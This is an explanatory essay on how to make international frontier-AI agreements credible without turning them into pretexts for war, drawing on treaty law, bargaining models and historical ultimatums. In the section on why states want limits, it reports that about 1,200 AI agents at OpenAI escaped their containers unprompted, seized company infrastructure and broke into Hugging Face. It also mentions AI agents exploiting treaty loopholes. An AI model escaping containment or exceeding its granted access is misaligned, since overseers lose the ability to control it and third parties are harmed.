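# Designing international frontier-AI agreements that are credible and cannot serve as pretexts for conflict

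## What makes an AI agreement credible, and how it could become a pretext

An international frontier-AI agreement commits governments to rules on how they and the companies on their territory build and use the most capable general-purpose AI models and develop stronger ones. It could cap the size of training runs, require tests before release, or ban attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. It is credible if the parties can carry out its terms, can check each other's compliance, and have reason to keep to them. It becomes a pretext when a government cites it to justify coercion or war that it is pursuing for another reason.

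Suppose a draft treaty gives every party ninety days to declare each advanced AI chip on its territory, including military ones, and to prove that no undeclared chips remain. No government could comply, because companies resell chips, smugglers move them, intelligence agencies will not list theirs, and no inspection can prove that a large country contains no hidden chips. A government that read the text carefully would reject it, and any that signed would be in breach once the ninety days ended.

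The same draft could also include a preamble that describes uncontrolled AI as a threat to human survival and a clause that lets parties take "all necessary measures" against states outside the treaty. If one state then refused to join, a rival that had wanted for years to set back that state's technology industry could announce that the refusal proved hostile intent and bomb the state's largest data centre.

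Both cases are invented, but the link between them applies more widely. If no state can meet a term, the other side must either refuse it or sign and then break it, and the drafter can know this before talks begin. If the drafter's government then treats refusal or breach as grounds for force, it has largely decided the outcome in advance. Someone who overreaches in good faith, out of real fear of AI, may write the same clause as someone who wants a war, and a later government with other aims can use the record of refusal to justify force.

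The fear of a pretext also makes agreement harder. A government that expects any finding of breach to be used to justify an attack has good reason to reject even terms it could easily meet, since complying may mean giving a list of its data centres to the state most likely to bomb them. Safeguards against abuse therefore help make an agreement acceptable, even though many unrealistic drafts will be abandoned without causing harm and a determined government can use a modest treaty as a pretext too.

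### From signature to binding law

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, even if it is called a convention, protocol or pact. A political commitment is a promise by governments that creates no legal duty, so a government that breaks it damages its reputation but does not violate the law. Whether a promise is legally binding depends more on what the parties intend than on its form. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, even a spoken promise from one foreign minister to another can bind like a treaty if the parties mean it to.

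Most important treaties bind a state only after several steps. Negotiators adopt a text, and governments sign it. Where the treaty provides for ratification, signing shows a willingness to continue but does not yet establish consent to be bound, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing does immediately oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state formally consents by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force, which commonly requires a minimum number of ratifications.

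Years can pass between signing a treaty and being bound by it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 20 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reported that the convention was still not in force by September 2026.

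Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain the reputational benefit when they sign. Ratification is more burdensome because it can require new domestic rules, and because entry into force would create a conference of the parties, a standing forum that would interpret the text and follow how states apply it. Portfolio adds that governments may hesitate to limit their own regulatory options while competitors do not take on similar duties at the same pace. This convention does not cap anyone's AI development, and a treaty that did would presumably meet more resistance.

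Political commitments are quicker. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement that 22 leaders had endorsed. The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment, and UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification (the methods parties use to check that others keep an agreement) and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) shows, and neither the United States nor China had endorsed it at launch.

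An international body can become effective even if it starts without a binding agreement. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. About 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards, largely because banks avoid countries on its blacklist. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, uses this case to argue for a similar body for AI, which he thinks governments could set up within months (Trager 2026, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a *Foreign Affairs* article in Greek translation).

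A state that never signed a treaty, a state that signed but has not ratified it, and a party that broke it while it was in force have different legal positions. Calling all three violators helps a government build a pretext for war.

### Why inspectors can count compute

Arms control works best on things that inspectors can count, such as missiles or warheads. A finished AI model is a poor candidate, since it is a computer file that anyone with access can copy. Training a frontier model is different. It takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the developer needs specialised chips to perform them. The total is roughly

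*chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training.*

An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second when it runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. In 100 days, 10,000 chips running at that rate perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer with only 100 such chips would need about 27 years for the same computation. So anyone who wants to train a very large model in a useful time has to gather, house, power and cool many chips. The 10,000 chips alone draw about 7 megawatts. Installations of that size and larger leave traces in construction, electricity use and waste heat, some of which satellites can detect.

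This is why many proposals for AI limits use a compute threshold, a limit stated as a number of operations or chips. Chips can also be counted in the supply chain, because few countries make the essential inputs. Trager points to lithography machines from the Netherlands, advanced optics from Germany, memory from South Korea and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. Someone who knows how many chips the factories produced and where they went can check what each state declares.

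Counting chips shows what a state could train, but not what it is training, and a data centre that serves thousands of ordinary customers can also host a forbidden run. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. A data centre's size makes it easy to attack as well as to count, and an inventory drawn up for inspectors would work equally well as a target list.

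### Why states want limits and why they resist them

Fear of losing control of AI has become the most prominent motive for limiting it. According to Trager, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, without human prompting, escaped their digital containers in 2026, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has since warned that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them. It sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that the institute believes this but is not certain of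 it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The second worry is misuse. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A state can defend its own networks, but it cannot by itself stop another government from letting dangerous models spread.

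A government that expects a rival to get far more capable AI first may fear for its security, economy or standing. It can accept the rival's lead, try to negotiate limits before the rival deploys the system, or threaten sanctions, sabotage or worse. Negotiation looks like the least bad option if the rival can give convincing assurances.

That same lead is why the state in front resists limits. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. He put the lead at a year or more, in remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When one state is ahead, even a sincere proposal will raise suspicion. The leader suspects that a limit proposed by a state behind it is a trick to let others catch up, while other states may see a limit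 proposed by the leader as an attempt to keep them behind.

Other obstacles would remain even if governments trusted each other's motives. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, describes several. Monitoring may have to be so intrusive that it reveals military or commercial secrets. A state that gives up its own AI development in return for a share of the benefits has to trust the leader to keep sharing them once the leader is much stronger. AI agents may also find and exploit loopholes in the agreement, with or without orders from their government. The article proposes building AI agents that refuse actions that would violate a designated treaty, but this depends on technical and legal advances that it treats as unfinished.

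### When international law permits force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits member states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The Charter allows two main exceptions.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report at once to the Security Council. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Even the more permissive view generally requires that an attack be about to happen, and a rival's training run that might produce a dangerous system in a year or two falls well short of that.

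The other exception is that the Security Council may authorise force if it finds a threat to the peace. Authorisation takes nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both hold a veto, so in practice the Council cannot authorise force against either. It could conceivably do so against a smaller state with a dangerous AI project.

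Refusing to sign a treaty falls under neither exception, so it gives no other government a right to use force. The refusal is not an armed attack, and because treaties bind only the states that consent to them, a state that stays out has not breached the treaty. The "all necessary measures" clause in the invented draft could not change this, because Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement. A breach by an actual party is a legal wrong and can justify a response, but it does not by itself lift the ban on force.

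Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), a treaty is void if a state obtained it through the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. A government that threatens to attack unless another state signs therefore gets neither a valid treaty nor a lawful basis for war. On the usual reading, the article does not cover economic pressure, so export bans or trade sanctions aimed at winning a signature raise separate questions.

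An agreement could still become a pretext for an attack. A government that wants to attack will probably claim self-defence, presenting a refusal as evidence of a secret programme and the programme as evidence of a planned attack. It will seldom argue that the refusal alone entitles it to attack. Treaty language about extinction can strengthen the self-defence claim, particularly if the text sets no standard of proof.

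### The position in December 2026

Research groups have published full draft agreements, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and another called Plan A. Governments have agreed only on dialogue, an incident channel through which the United States and China would warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, and a spoken understanding on military AI. No government has formally proposed a binding international limit on frontier AI. The newest government proposal, Burnham's "Manchester Compact" for the G20, sets four broad guardrails on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, and Britain hopes it will be signed in November 2027. The bills to ban superintelligence described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) would change American and British law but bind no other state.

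## How a demand made to be refused can justify a war

Leaders who have decided on war still have to persuade parliaments, allies and their own public, who may not find the real reasons urgent enough. A rejected demand lets the government say that it tried to settle the matter and the other side refused. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow described this method in *Between Peace and War* (1981), a study of international crises.

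### Lebow's five steps

Many crises are contests of nerve, in which each government threatens war and hopes the other will give way. In what Lebow called a "justification of hostility" crisis, one government has already chosen war, and a concession from its opponent would be unwelcome. It proceeds in five steps:

1. It exploits a provocation, such as an assassination or a clash at sea, to arouse public opinion.
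2. It responds with demands that the opponent cannot accept.
3. It grounds the demands in principles that other states share, such as the right to suppress terrorism.
4. It denies or understates what it is really after.
5. When the opponent refuses, it treats the refusal as a cause for war.

The hard part is making a demand that looks reasonable to outsiders but is intolerable to the state that receives it, as steps two and three require. A demand for a province would convince nobody, but demands for access, inspections or a role in police work are more effective because the receiving state bears the whole loss of sovereignty and outsiders hardly notice it. Any serious AI agreement will contain terms of this sort.

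Lebow's category may be too neat. Gurantz (2024) argues in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine* that governments try to justify themselves in every crisis, including those in which they hope the opponent will back down, so justification is a motive that varies in strength rather than the mark of a separate type of crisis. Leaders can also convince themselves of claims that outsiders find absurd, which makes the distinction between a pretext and a sincere reason less clear.

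The terms don't have to be harsh, either. Gurantz draws on the political scientist Evan Braden Montgomery, who uses "counterfeit diplomacy" to mean offers that a government makes in order to have them rejected. In most of Montgomery's cases, the offers were fairly accommodating. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the United States proposed meetings with Iraq, with no intention of changing its position, so that it could blame Iraq for turning down a peaceful way out. The main danger for a government making such an offer is that the opponent may accept it.

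A draft treaty can serve the same purpose as an ultimatum. On 17 December 2021, with its troops massing around Ukraine, Russia presented one draft to the United States and another to NATO. The terms would have required NATO to stop admitting members and to keep its forces out of the Eastern European states that had already joined. Gurantz thinks the drafts were so unacceptable that Russia seemed to want them rejected, though he leaves to future historians the question of whether another deal could have prevented the February 2022 invasion.

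### What a refusal has to be worth

War destroys things that both sides could have kept. Two governments that agree on how a war would go should therefore be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) built a bargaining model on this observation in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The model also shows how much a government must gain from a refusal before provoking one is worthwhile.

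States A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is therefore worth

*to A: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5*

*to B: 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.*

B will accept any settlement that leaves it at least 0.3, so A can ask for as much as 0.7. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war. Every division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore at least as good as war for both sides. The width of that range, 0.2, is the sum of what the two sides would lose by fighting.

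If A cares only about the prize, it asks for 0.7 and gets it. If it asks for 0.75, B would keep only 0.25, so B refuses, they fight, and A ends up with 0.5. Overreaching has cost A 0.2. It makes sense only if the refusal itself brings A some gain *G* large enough that

*0.5 + G > 0.7, or G > 0.2.*

*G* could be support at home that the leader would not otherwise have, the goodwill of allies, or an aim outside the stated dispute, such as overthrowing B's government.

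The argument is harder to make for allies who join the fighting. Suppose a refusal brings in an ally who raises A's chance of winning to 0.8. War is then worth 0.7 to A but only 0.1 to B. If B foresees this, it will accept any demand up to 0.9, including the 0.75 that A expected it to reject, and A would do better to take 0.9 than to fight. So A gains from provoking a refusal to bring in such an ally only if B doesn't foresee the ally's entry, or if A values the alliance for some other purpose. The weaker the opponent's position, the more outrageous a demand must be for the opponent to refuse it.

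An honest government can also demand 0.75. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states still fight. One is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. If A wrongly believes that war would cost B 0.2, it will expect B to accept any demand up to 0.8, so a war that follows a demand of 0.75 is a mistake. The other is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. B may refuse even 0.6 if conceding that much would weaken it in the next dispute, since nothing stops A from demanding more later. A government deciding whether to surrender nuclear material or AI chips faces this problem.

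A refused demand is weak evidence of motive without some evidence of whether the government that made it wanted the other side to accept. Such evidence exists for July 1914.

### Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Ministers in Vienna blamed Serbia, and when they met on 7 July, most of them wanted war. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, resisted. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, he was the only minister to warn against haste, and he made the others agree that Vienna would first present concrete demands to Serbia and fight only if Serbia rejected them. The other ministers wanted the demands to be so severe that Serbia would almost certainly reject them.

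Three days later the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, explained his thinking to the German ambassador, Heinrich von Tschirschky, who reported it to Berlin in a top-secret telegram, published in English as *Germany and the Ultimatum* (1914). Berchtold thought that making demands before attacking would spare Austria-Hungary the condemnation a surprise attack would bring, put Serbia in the wrong, and make it easier for Romania and Britain to stay neutral. These advantages are *G* in the model. He was considering a 48-hour time limit and demands that Serbia could not possibly meet, and said he would find it "very disagreeable" if the Serbs accepted everything.

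Tschirschky reported this at second hand, and Berchtold had reason to sound resolute to an ally pressing him to act. But other evidence supports his account. Rauchensteiner quotes Vienna's instruction to its envoy in Belgrade, Baron Giesl, to break off relations and leave however the Serbs reacted. Berchtold also suggested that the war minister and the chief of the general staff go on holiday to avoid raising suspicion.

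Vienna then waited for the French president to finish a visit to St Petersburg, because it feared that Russia and France would otherwise coordinate their response, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). At 6 pm on 23 July, Giesl delivered the note, which made ten demands and gave Serbia 48 hours to answer. *The Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia* (Berchtold, 1914) opens by quoting a declaration that Serbia made on 31 March 1909, after Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, so Vienna could present its new demands as the enforcement of an old promise. Most of the demands concerned hostile newspapers, nationalist societies, and officers and officials whom Vienna wanted removed. Point 5 would have let Austro-Hungarian representatives help suppress subversive movements in Serbia, and point 6 would have let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the murder inquiry there. Lebow notes that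 most European statesmen did not fear for the peace until they learned of these terms.

Serbia answered just before the deadline on 25 July. Its prime minister, Nikola Pašić, had told his legations by telegram that the reply would be "quite conciliatory on all points" (World War I Document Archive). Serbia flatly rejected only point 6. Giesl broke off relations at once and left Belgrade, and Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. The same day, the German emperor, Wilhelm II, read the Serbian reply and wrote on it that every reason for war had gone.

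Historians disagree about how much Serbia conceded. Gurantz follows the usual count, in which Serbia accepted nine of the ten demands. Christopher Clark, whose book *The Sleepwalkers* reopened the question in 2012, reads the reply as a politely worded rejection of most points. He also stresses that Serbian officers were involved in the plot, which made a demand for outside investigators less unreasonable than it sounds. There is less doubt about which governments wanted peace. 1914-1918 Online's *July Crisis 1914* (2018) contrasts governments that kept looking for a diplomatic solution with Vienna and Berlin, which wanted neither a conference nor mediation.

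These judgments are compatible, and Clark accepts that Vienna expected a refusal. Austria-Hungary had a real grievance and made some demands that an honest investigator might have made, but Berchtold still hoped Serbia would refuse. If so, we cannot tell from a demand's merit whether a government made it in good faith.

### The Rambouillet draft, 1999

Clark has called the ultimatum of 1914 a great deal milder than the terms NATO countries put to Yugoslavia in 1999 over Kosovo, a Serbian province with an Albanian majority, where Yugoslav and Serbian forces were fighting Albanian rebels. After about 45 Albanians were killed in the village of Račak on 15 January, six powers known as the Contact Group, including the United States and Russia, summoned both sides to Rambouillet, near Paris, and NATO threatened air strikes.

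Talks opened on 6 February. During the talks, the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that NATO would bomb if only the Serbs blocked a deal, but not if the Albanians did. NATO therefore needed an Albanian signature before it could put military pressure on Belgrade. The database entry *Interim Agreement for Peace and Self-Government in Kosovo (Rambouillet Accord)* (1999) dates the text to 23 February and lists signatures only from members of the Kosovo delegation. The Albanians signed on 18 March. Yugoslavia and Serbia did not sign, and the Russian negotiator, Boris Mayorski, refused to witness the document. NATO began bombing on 24 March.

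The public heard mostly about self-government. The U.S. Department of State's *Rambouillet Agreement* (1999), a fact sheet of 1 March, described a three-year interim arrangement that gave Kosovo a president, an assembly and courts, and stationed international troops throughout the province. The controversial part was Appendix B to the military implementation chapter, which set out the legal status of the NATO-led force. Paragraph 8 would have given NATO personnel and equipment, as defined in PHDN's *Rambouillet Accord Part 8*, "free and unrestricted passage and unimpeded access" throughout Yugoslavia, including its airspace and waters, with the right to camp, manoeuvre and use any facilities they required. An excerpt published as *Appendix B* shows that NATO personnel could also have crossed the border without passports or visas, and that NATO would have been immune from all civil, administrative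 and criminal process.

Few people outside the talks knew this when the bombing started. According to the German weekly Jungle World, the wording became public because a centre in Tirana close to the Albanian rebels posted it online, breaking an agreement with the Western negotiators. The Congressional Record's *Printing of Rambouillet Agreement* shows that on 3 May, in the sixth week of bombing, Senator Don Nickles asked to have the 44-page text printed for the Senate.

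Critics concluded that NATO had wanted a refusal. Henry Kissinger called the text an excuse to start bombing. John Gilbert, a British defence minister during the war, told a parliamentary committee in 2000 that the terms were deliberately intolerable.

Western negotiators described Appendix B as routine. Troops abroad need a status-of-forces agreement, which covers matters such as border crossings and who may prosecute a soldier. The drafters took standard wording from the arrangements NATO had used in Bosnia after 1995. A force in landlocked Kosovo might also need to cross the rest of Yugoslavia. By their account, the Yugoslav delegation never made an issue of the appendix. Belgrade objected to having any NATO force in Kosovo, and to a clause under which an international meeting would take up the province's final status after three years.

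If that is right, Appendix B did not cause the failure, because Belgrade would have refused even without it. The settlement that ended the war in June confined the force to Kosovo and dropped the wider access. Critics take this as proof that milder terms were available in March, while defenders answer that the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted a foreign force only after 78 days of bombing. The public evidence is not enough to show which side is right. A concealed aim is also hard to find, since NATO governments said openly that they wanted Serbian forces to stop attacking Albanians, and many of them plainly meant it.

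The clause did damage either way. The UK House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2000 that, whatever the clause's effect on the talks, NATO had made "a serious blunder" by including it, because Yugoslavia could never have accepted it. Drafters who copy a template can produce a text that looks like a pretext, and drafters of AI agreements will have many inspection and immunity clauses to copy.

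### An inspection ultimatum for Iraq, 2002

On 23 July 2002 Tony Blair met his senior ministers and officials to discuss Iraq. The minutes, written by the Downing Street foreign policy aide Matthew Rycroft and published by a newspaper on 1 May 2005, are now known as the Downing Street memo (reproduced in PBS, 2005). According to the memo, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, thought it clear that George W. Bush had made up his mind to take military action. But Straw thought the case was thin, because Saddam Hussein was not threatening his neighbours and had less weapons capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. He wanted Britain to prepare an ultimatum requiring Saddam to let UN weapons inspectors back in, which "would also help with the legal justification for the use of force". The attorney general had warned that a wish for regime change was no legal basis for war. At the end of the meeting,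 Straw was told to work up the ultimatum "discreetly".

In a blunter Cabinet Office paper of 21 July, written for the same meeting, officials considered it just possible to word an ultimatum that Saddam would reject and that other governments would not find unreasonable. Without such an ultimatum or an Iraqi attack, they thought Britain was very unlikely to have a legal basis for war by January 2003. An ultimatum of this kind combines Lebow's second and third steps.

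When the documents leaked, Bush and Blair said that they had gone to the UN to avoid a war. The journalist Michael Smith thought the papers contradicted them, in a report quoted in SourceWatch's *The leaked Cabinet Office briefing paper, July 21, 2002*. The best evidence for the leaders' account is an earlier British paper of 8 March 2002, quoted in HeraldNet's *Excerpts from the Downing Street memos*. It states that Saddam would probably readmit inspectors only if he believed in a threat of large-scale force. Someone who wanted only disarmament might therefore have recommended the same ultimatum. But the paper also states that no legal justification for invasion existed and that Britain would need one. All these documents come from London, so they show only what British ministers and officials believed about American intentions.

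Iraq accepted the Security Council's demands in Resolution 1441, as Berchtold had feared Serbia would accept his, and let in the inspectors, who resumed work on 27 November 2002. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq was not cooperating fully. On 17 March 2003 Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. Inspectors could not have certified that this demand was met, and the invasion began on 20 March. In 2016 a British public inquiry under John Chilcot found that Britain had joined the invasion before peaceful options were exhausted.

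War may follow even if the target accepts a demand, because the government that made the demand can dispute how well the target has complied or ask for something new.

### The US-Iran talks of 2025 and 2026

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme is unresolved, and no internal record comparable to Tschirschky's telegram is public. The dispute concerns uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope usable as fuel. Power reactors need uranium enriched to a few percent, while bombs need about 90 percent. By mid-2025 Iran had a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

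Nuclear talks between the United States and Iran began in Oman on 12 April 2025, after Donald Trump gave Iran about two months to reach a deal. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, first spoke of capping enrichment at 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement, but said a day later that Iran must end enrichment altogether. Iran offered to limit enrichment levels and accept inspections, but would not give up enrichment on its soil. The two sides had held five rounds and planned a sixth for 15 June. Israel attacked on 13 June, a day after the board of the UN's nuclear agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

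A new series of talks reached Geneva in February 2026, while two American aircraft carriers were in the region. American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle those three sites, hand its enriched uranium to the United States and accept permanent limits, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. They insisted on zero enrichment, except possibly at very low levels for medical use. Four Iranian officials described a counterproposal under which Iran would suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a regional consortium. It would enrich only to 1.5 percent, for medical research, and dilute its 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in stages under inspection.

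The two positions had come close on paper over medical enrichment, but they remained far apart on the fate of the sites, how long the limits would last and where the uranium would go. JNS's *Tehran: US must drop its ‘excessive demands’* reported that after a round on Thursday 26 February, the Omani mediator spoke of "significant" progress and announced technical talks in Vienna for the following week. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, also saw progress but told Washington to drop its excessive demands. The same article cited a report that the Iranian delegation had rejected all of the American terms. JD Vance, the US vice president, said that everyone preferred diplomacy and that the outcome depended on what the Iranians did and said.

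The United States and Israel attacked on Saturday 28 February. Trump said that Iran had rejected every chance to renounce its nuclear ambitions, and urged Iranians to take over their government. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Saeed Khatibzadeh, said in an April interview during a temporary truce that Iran had negotiated in good faith and suffered unprovoked aggression in the middle of the talks (Associated Press, *Iranian official says US ‘maximalist’ demands stall face-to-face talks*, 2026).

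Trump's call for a change of government fits Lebow's account, since it suggests an aim that no Iranian concession on uranium could have satisfied. The timing fits too, because a government that still hoped Iran would agree would ordinarily have waited for Vienna. But the stockpile and the fear of it were real, and Washington may have concluded that Iran was stalling or would never keep a promise to stop. Fearon's commitment problem also explains Iran's refusal without assuming bad faith on either side, since a state that ships its uranium abroad exchanges its main means of bargaining for promises.

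Fighting and talking have since alternated. US officials said negotiators had narrowed the nuclear dispute to four key issues before another round of strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran’s enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026) reported that the uranium was again a sticking point in October in talks to end the war. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that Iran will not transfer it to any other country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile and mediators were warning of renewed conflict, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*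 (2026). Whatever Washington intended in February, Iran has now been bombed twice during negotiations and has less reason to trust any American assurance.

### Features that recur

The article *Ultimatums, bargaining, and the duty to preserve alternatives to war* also groups the Austrian ultimatum, Rambouillet and Iraq as demands that led to war. These three cases and Iran share four features, to different degrees.

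| Case | Time allowed | Room to change the terms | Term touching sovereignty | Forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, 1914 | 48 hours | None | Foreign officials in a criminal inquiry | Plans ready, open mobilisation only after the reply |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | One week, extended several times | Core principles fixed in advance | NATO access to the whole country | Air strikes already threatened |
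| Iraq, March 2003 | 48 hours | None | Departure of the head of state | More than 200,000 troops in the region |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | About two months, then a matter of weeks | Some, since talks were continuing | End of enrichment, surrender of uranium | Two aircraft carriers and other forces in 2026 |

A short deadline leaves no time for a mediator to propose a compromise or for a cabinet to ask what a clause means. A government may have innocent reasons to set one, above all to stop the other side from stalling. But a government that wants its demand accepted can extend the deadline when the answer is close to acceptance, as the Contact Group did at Rambouillet. In 1914 Britain and Russia asked Vienna for more time, and it refused.

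All-or-nothing terms turn a partial acceptance into a refusal. Serbia's reply would have been a promising start in an ordinary negotiation. But Vienna had demanded unconditional acceptance, so Serbia's rejection of one point out of ten was enough for Giesl, the Austro-Hungarian envoy, to leave Belgrade.

Terms that limit sovereignty are harder to judge, because inspections are impossible without them. They differ in how far they go beyond their stated purpose. An inspector has to enter a nuclear plant to see whether it is enriching uranium, but the settlement of June 1999 later showed that NATO could patrol Kosovo without unrestricted access to every Yugoslav airfield.

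Once its forces are in motion, a government has a reason to fight on schedule. Troops are expensive to keep at readiness and allies lose patience, so a commander will press for a decision while the opponent is still drafting its answer. Austria-Hungary, the exception in the table, kept its army quiet until the reply arrived because visible preparations would have spoiled the surprise. A government hiding its intentions may well do the same.

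The article on ultimatums concludes from such cases that states have a duty to avoid making demands that risk war. It argues that the state that refuses should face the same scrutiny, since a red line can also be needlessly rigid. For an AI agreement, this would mean examining both a demand for inspectors in every military data centre within ninety days and a government's refusal to allow any inspectors in.

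## Telling a demanding but sincere proposal from one made to fail

Real fear can lead a government to propose the same harsh treaty terms as a wish for war would. The government that receives the draft cannot read the proposer's internal messages, but it can watch how the proposer behaves.

Some invented numbers show how little the terms reveal by themselves. Suppose officials think a proposal is as likely to be sincere as to be made to fail. They expect a sincere proposer to make very hard demands 60 percent of the time, and an insincere one 90 percent of the time. When a very hard demand arrives, the chance that it is sincere is

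*(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.*

The severe terms lowered the officials' estimate of the chance that the proposer is sincere only from 50 percent to 40. Suppose the proposer also offers to pay for the other side's compliance, and that half of sincere proposers would do this but only one in ten insincere proposers would. The estimate should then rise to about 77 percent. Officials can therefore learn much more from conduct that would be awkward for a proposer hoping for a refusal than from the severity of the demands.

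### The joker in the package

In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), a study of the post-war talks between Washington and Moscow, John Spanier and Joseph Nogee used the word "joker" for a clause that a government puts into an attractive plan so that the other side must reject the whole plan and take the blame. A government usually uses a joker to win an argument, whereas the governments in Lebow's crises wanted a war. Nogee had already argued in *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960) that every plan from either side since 1945 contained at least one joker.

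His account of the talks on troop numbers shows how jokers work. In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the major powers cut their forces by a third. Equal percentage cuts sounded fair but would have left the West permanently inferior, because the Soviet army was so much larger. In May 1955 Moscow dropped the percentage and accepted a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men for itself, the United States and China, almost exactly what Western governments had suggested in 1952. It added a condition that states close their bases abroad, which would have ended NATO. A year later the United States rejected the figure it had once favoured and asked for 2.5 million. Moscow accepted 2.5 million in 1957, provided that a cut to 1.5 million followed.

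The two sides' stated positions kept getting closer. Nogee's explanation is that negotiators could give up one joker, a clause meant to be unacceptable to the other side, because they had another ready. A concession on a single clause is therefore poor evidence of good faith if the package remains unacceptable.

Nogee did not think every joker was a trick. Some may have been bargaining points, and others may have come from unresolved disputes between ministries. Governments can also withdraw jokers. In June 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to international control posts on its territory to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The United States responded by also demanding a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons, which it knew the Soviet Union would resist. It dropped the demand early in 1959, and in 1963 the two countries and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

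Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, argued in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) that governments also negotiate for what he called side effects, benefits that do not depend on reaching an agreement. They can use talks to spread propaganda, learn what the other side knows, impress third countries, or buy time for a military build-up. Some side effects are harmless or even useful, such as keeping in contact with an enemy.

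A government can want both an agreement and the side effects of proposing it, such as propaganda. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed that states disclose their armaments in stages, starting with the least sensitive. Any nation unwilling to do so "is not really interested in disarmament", Truman said in a speech published by the Truman Library (1951). In CIA's *Memorandum for General Smith from FNJ*, an American official thought that Washington could exploit the Soviet refusal of inspection for psychological effect, but that the proposal would keep looking like propaganda unless Washington pursued it long enough to show that it was settled policy. The Spectator (1951) judged that the propaganda explanation contained "some, but by no means all, of the truth". Persistence doesn't prove sincerity, though, because a government can easily repeat an unacceptable demand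 for years.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

AI campaigners still invoke the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Rufo Guerreschi, for instance, runs a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants Trump and Xi to lead a treaty that prevents superintelligence. Of the famous cases, the 1946 plan is also the one whose sincerity is hardest to judge.

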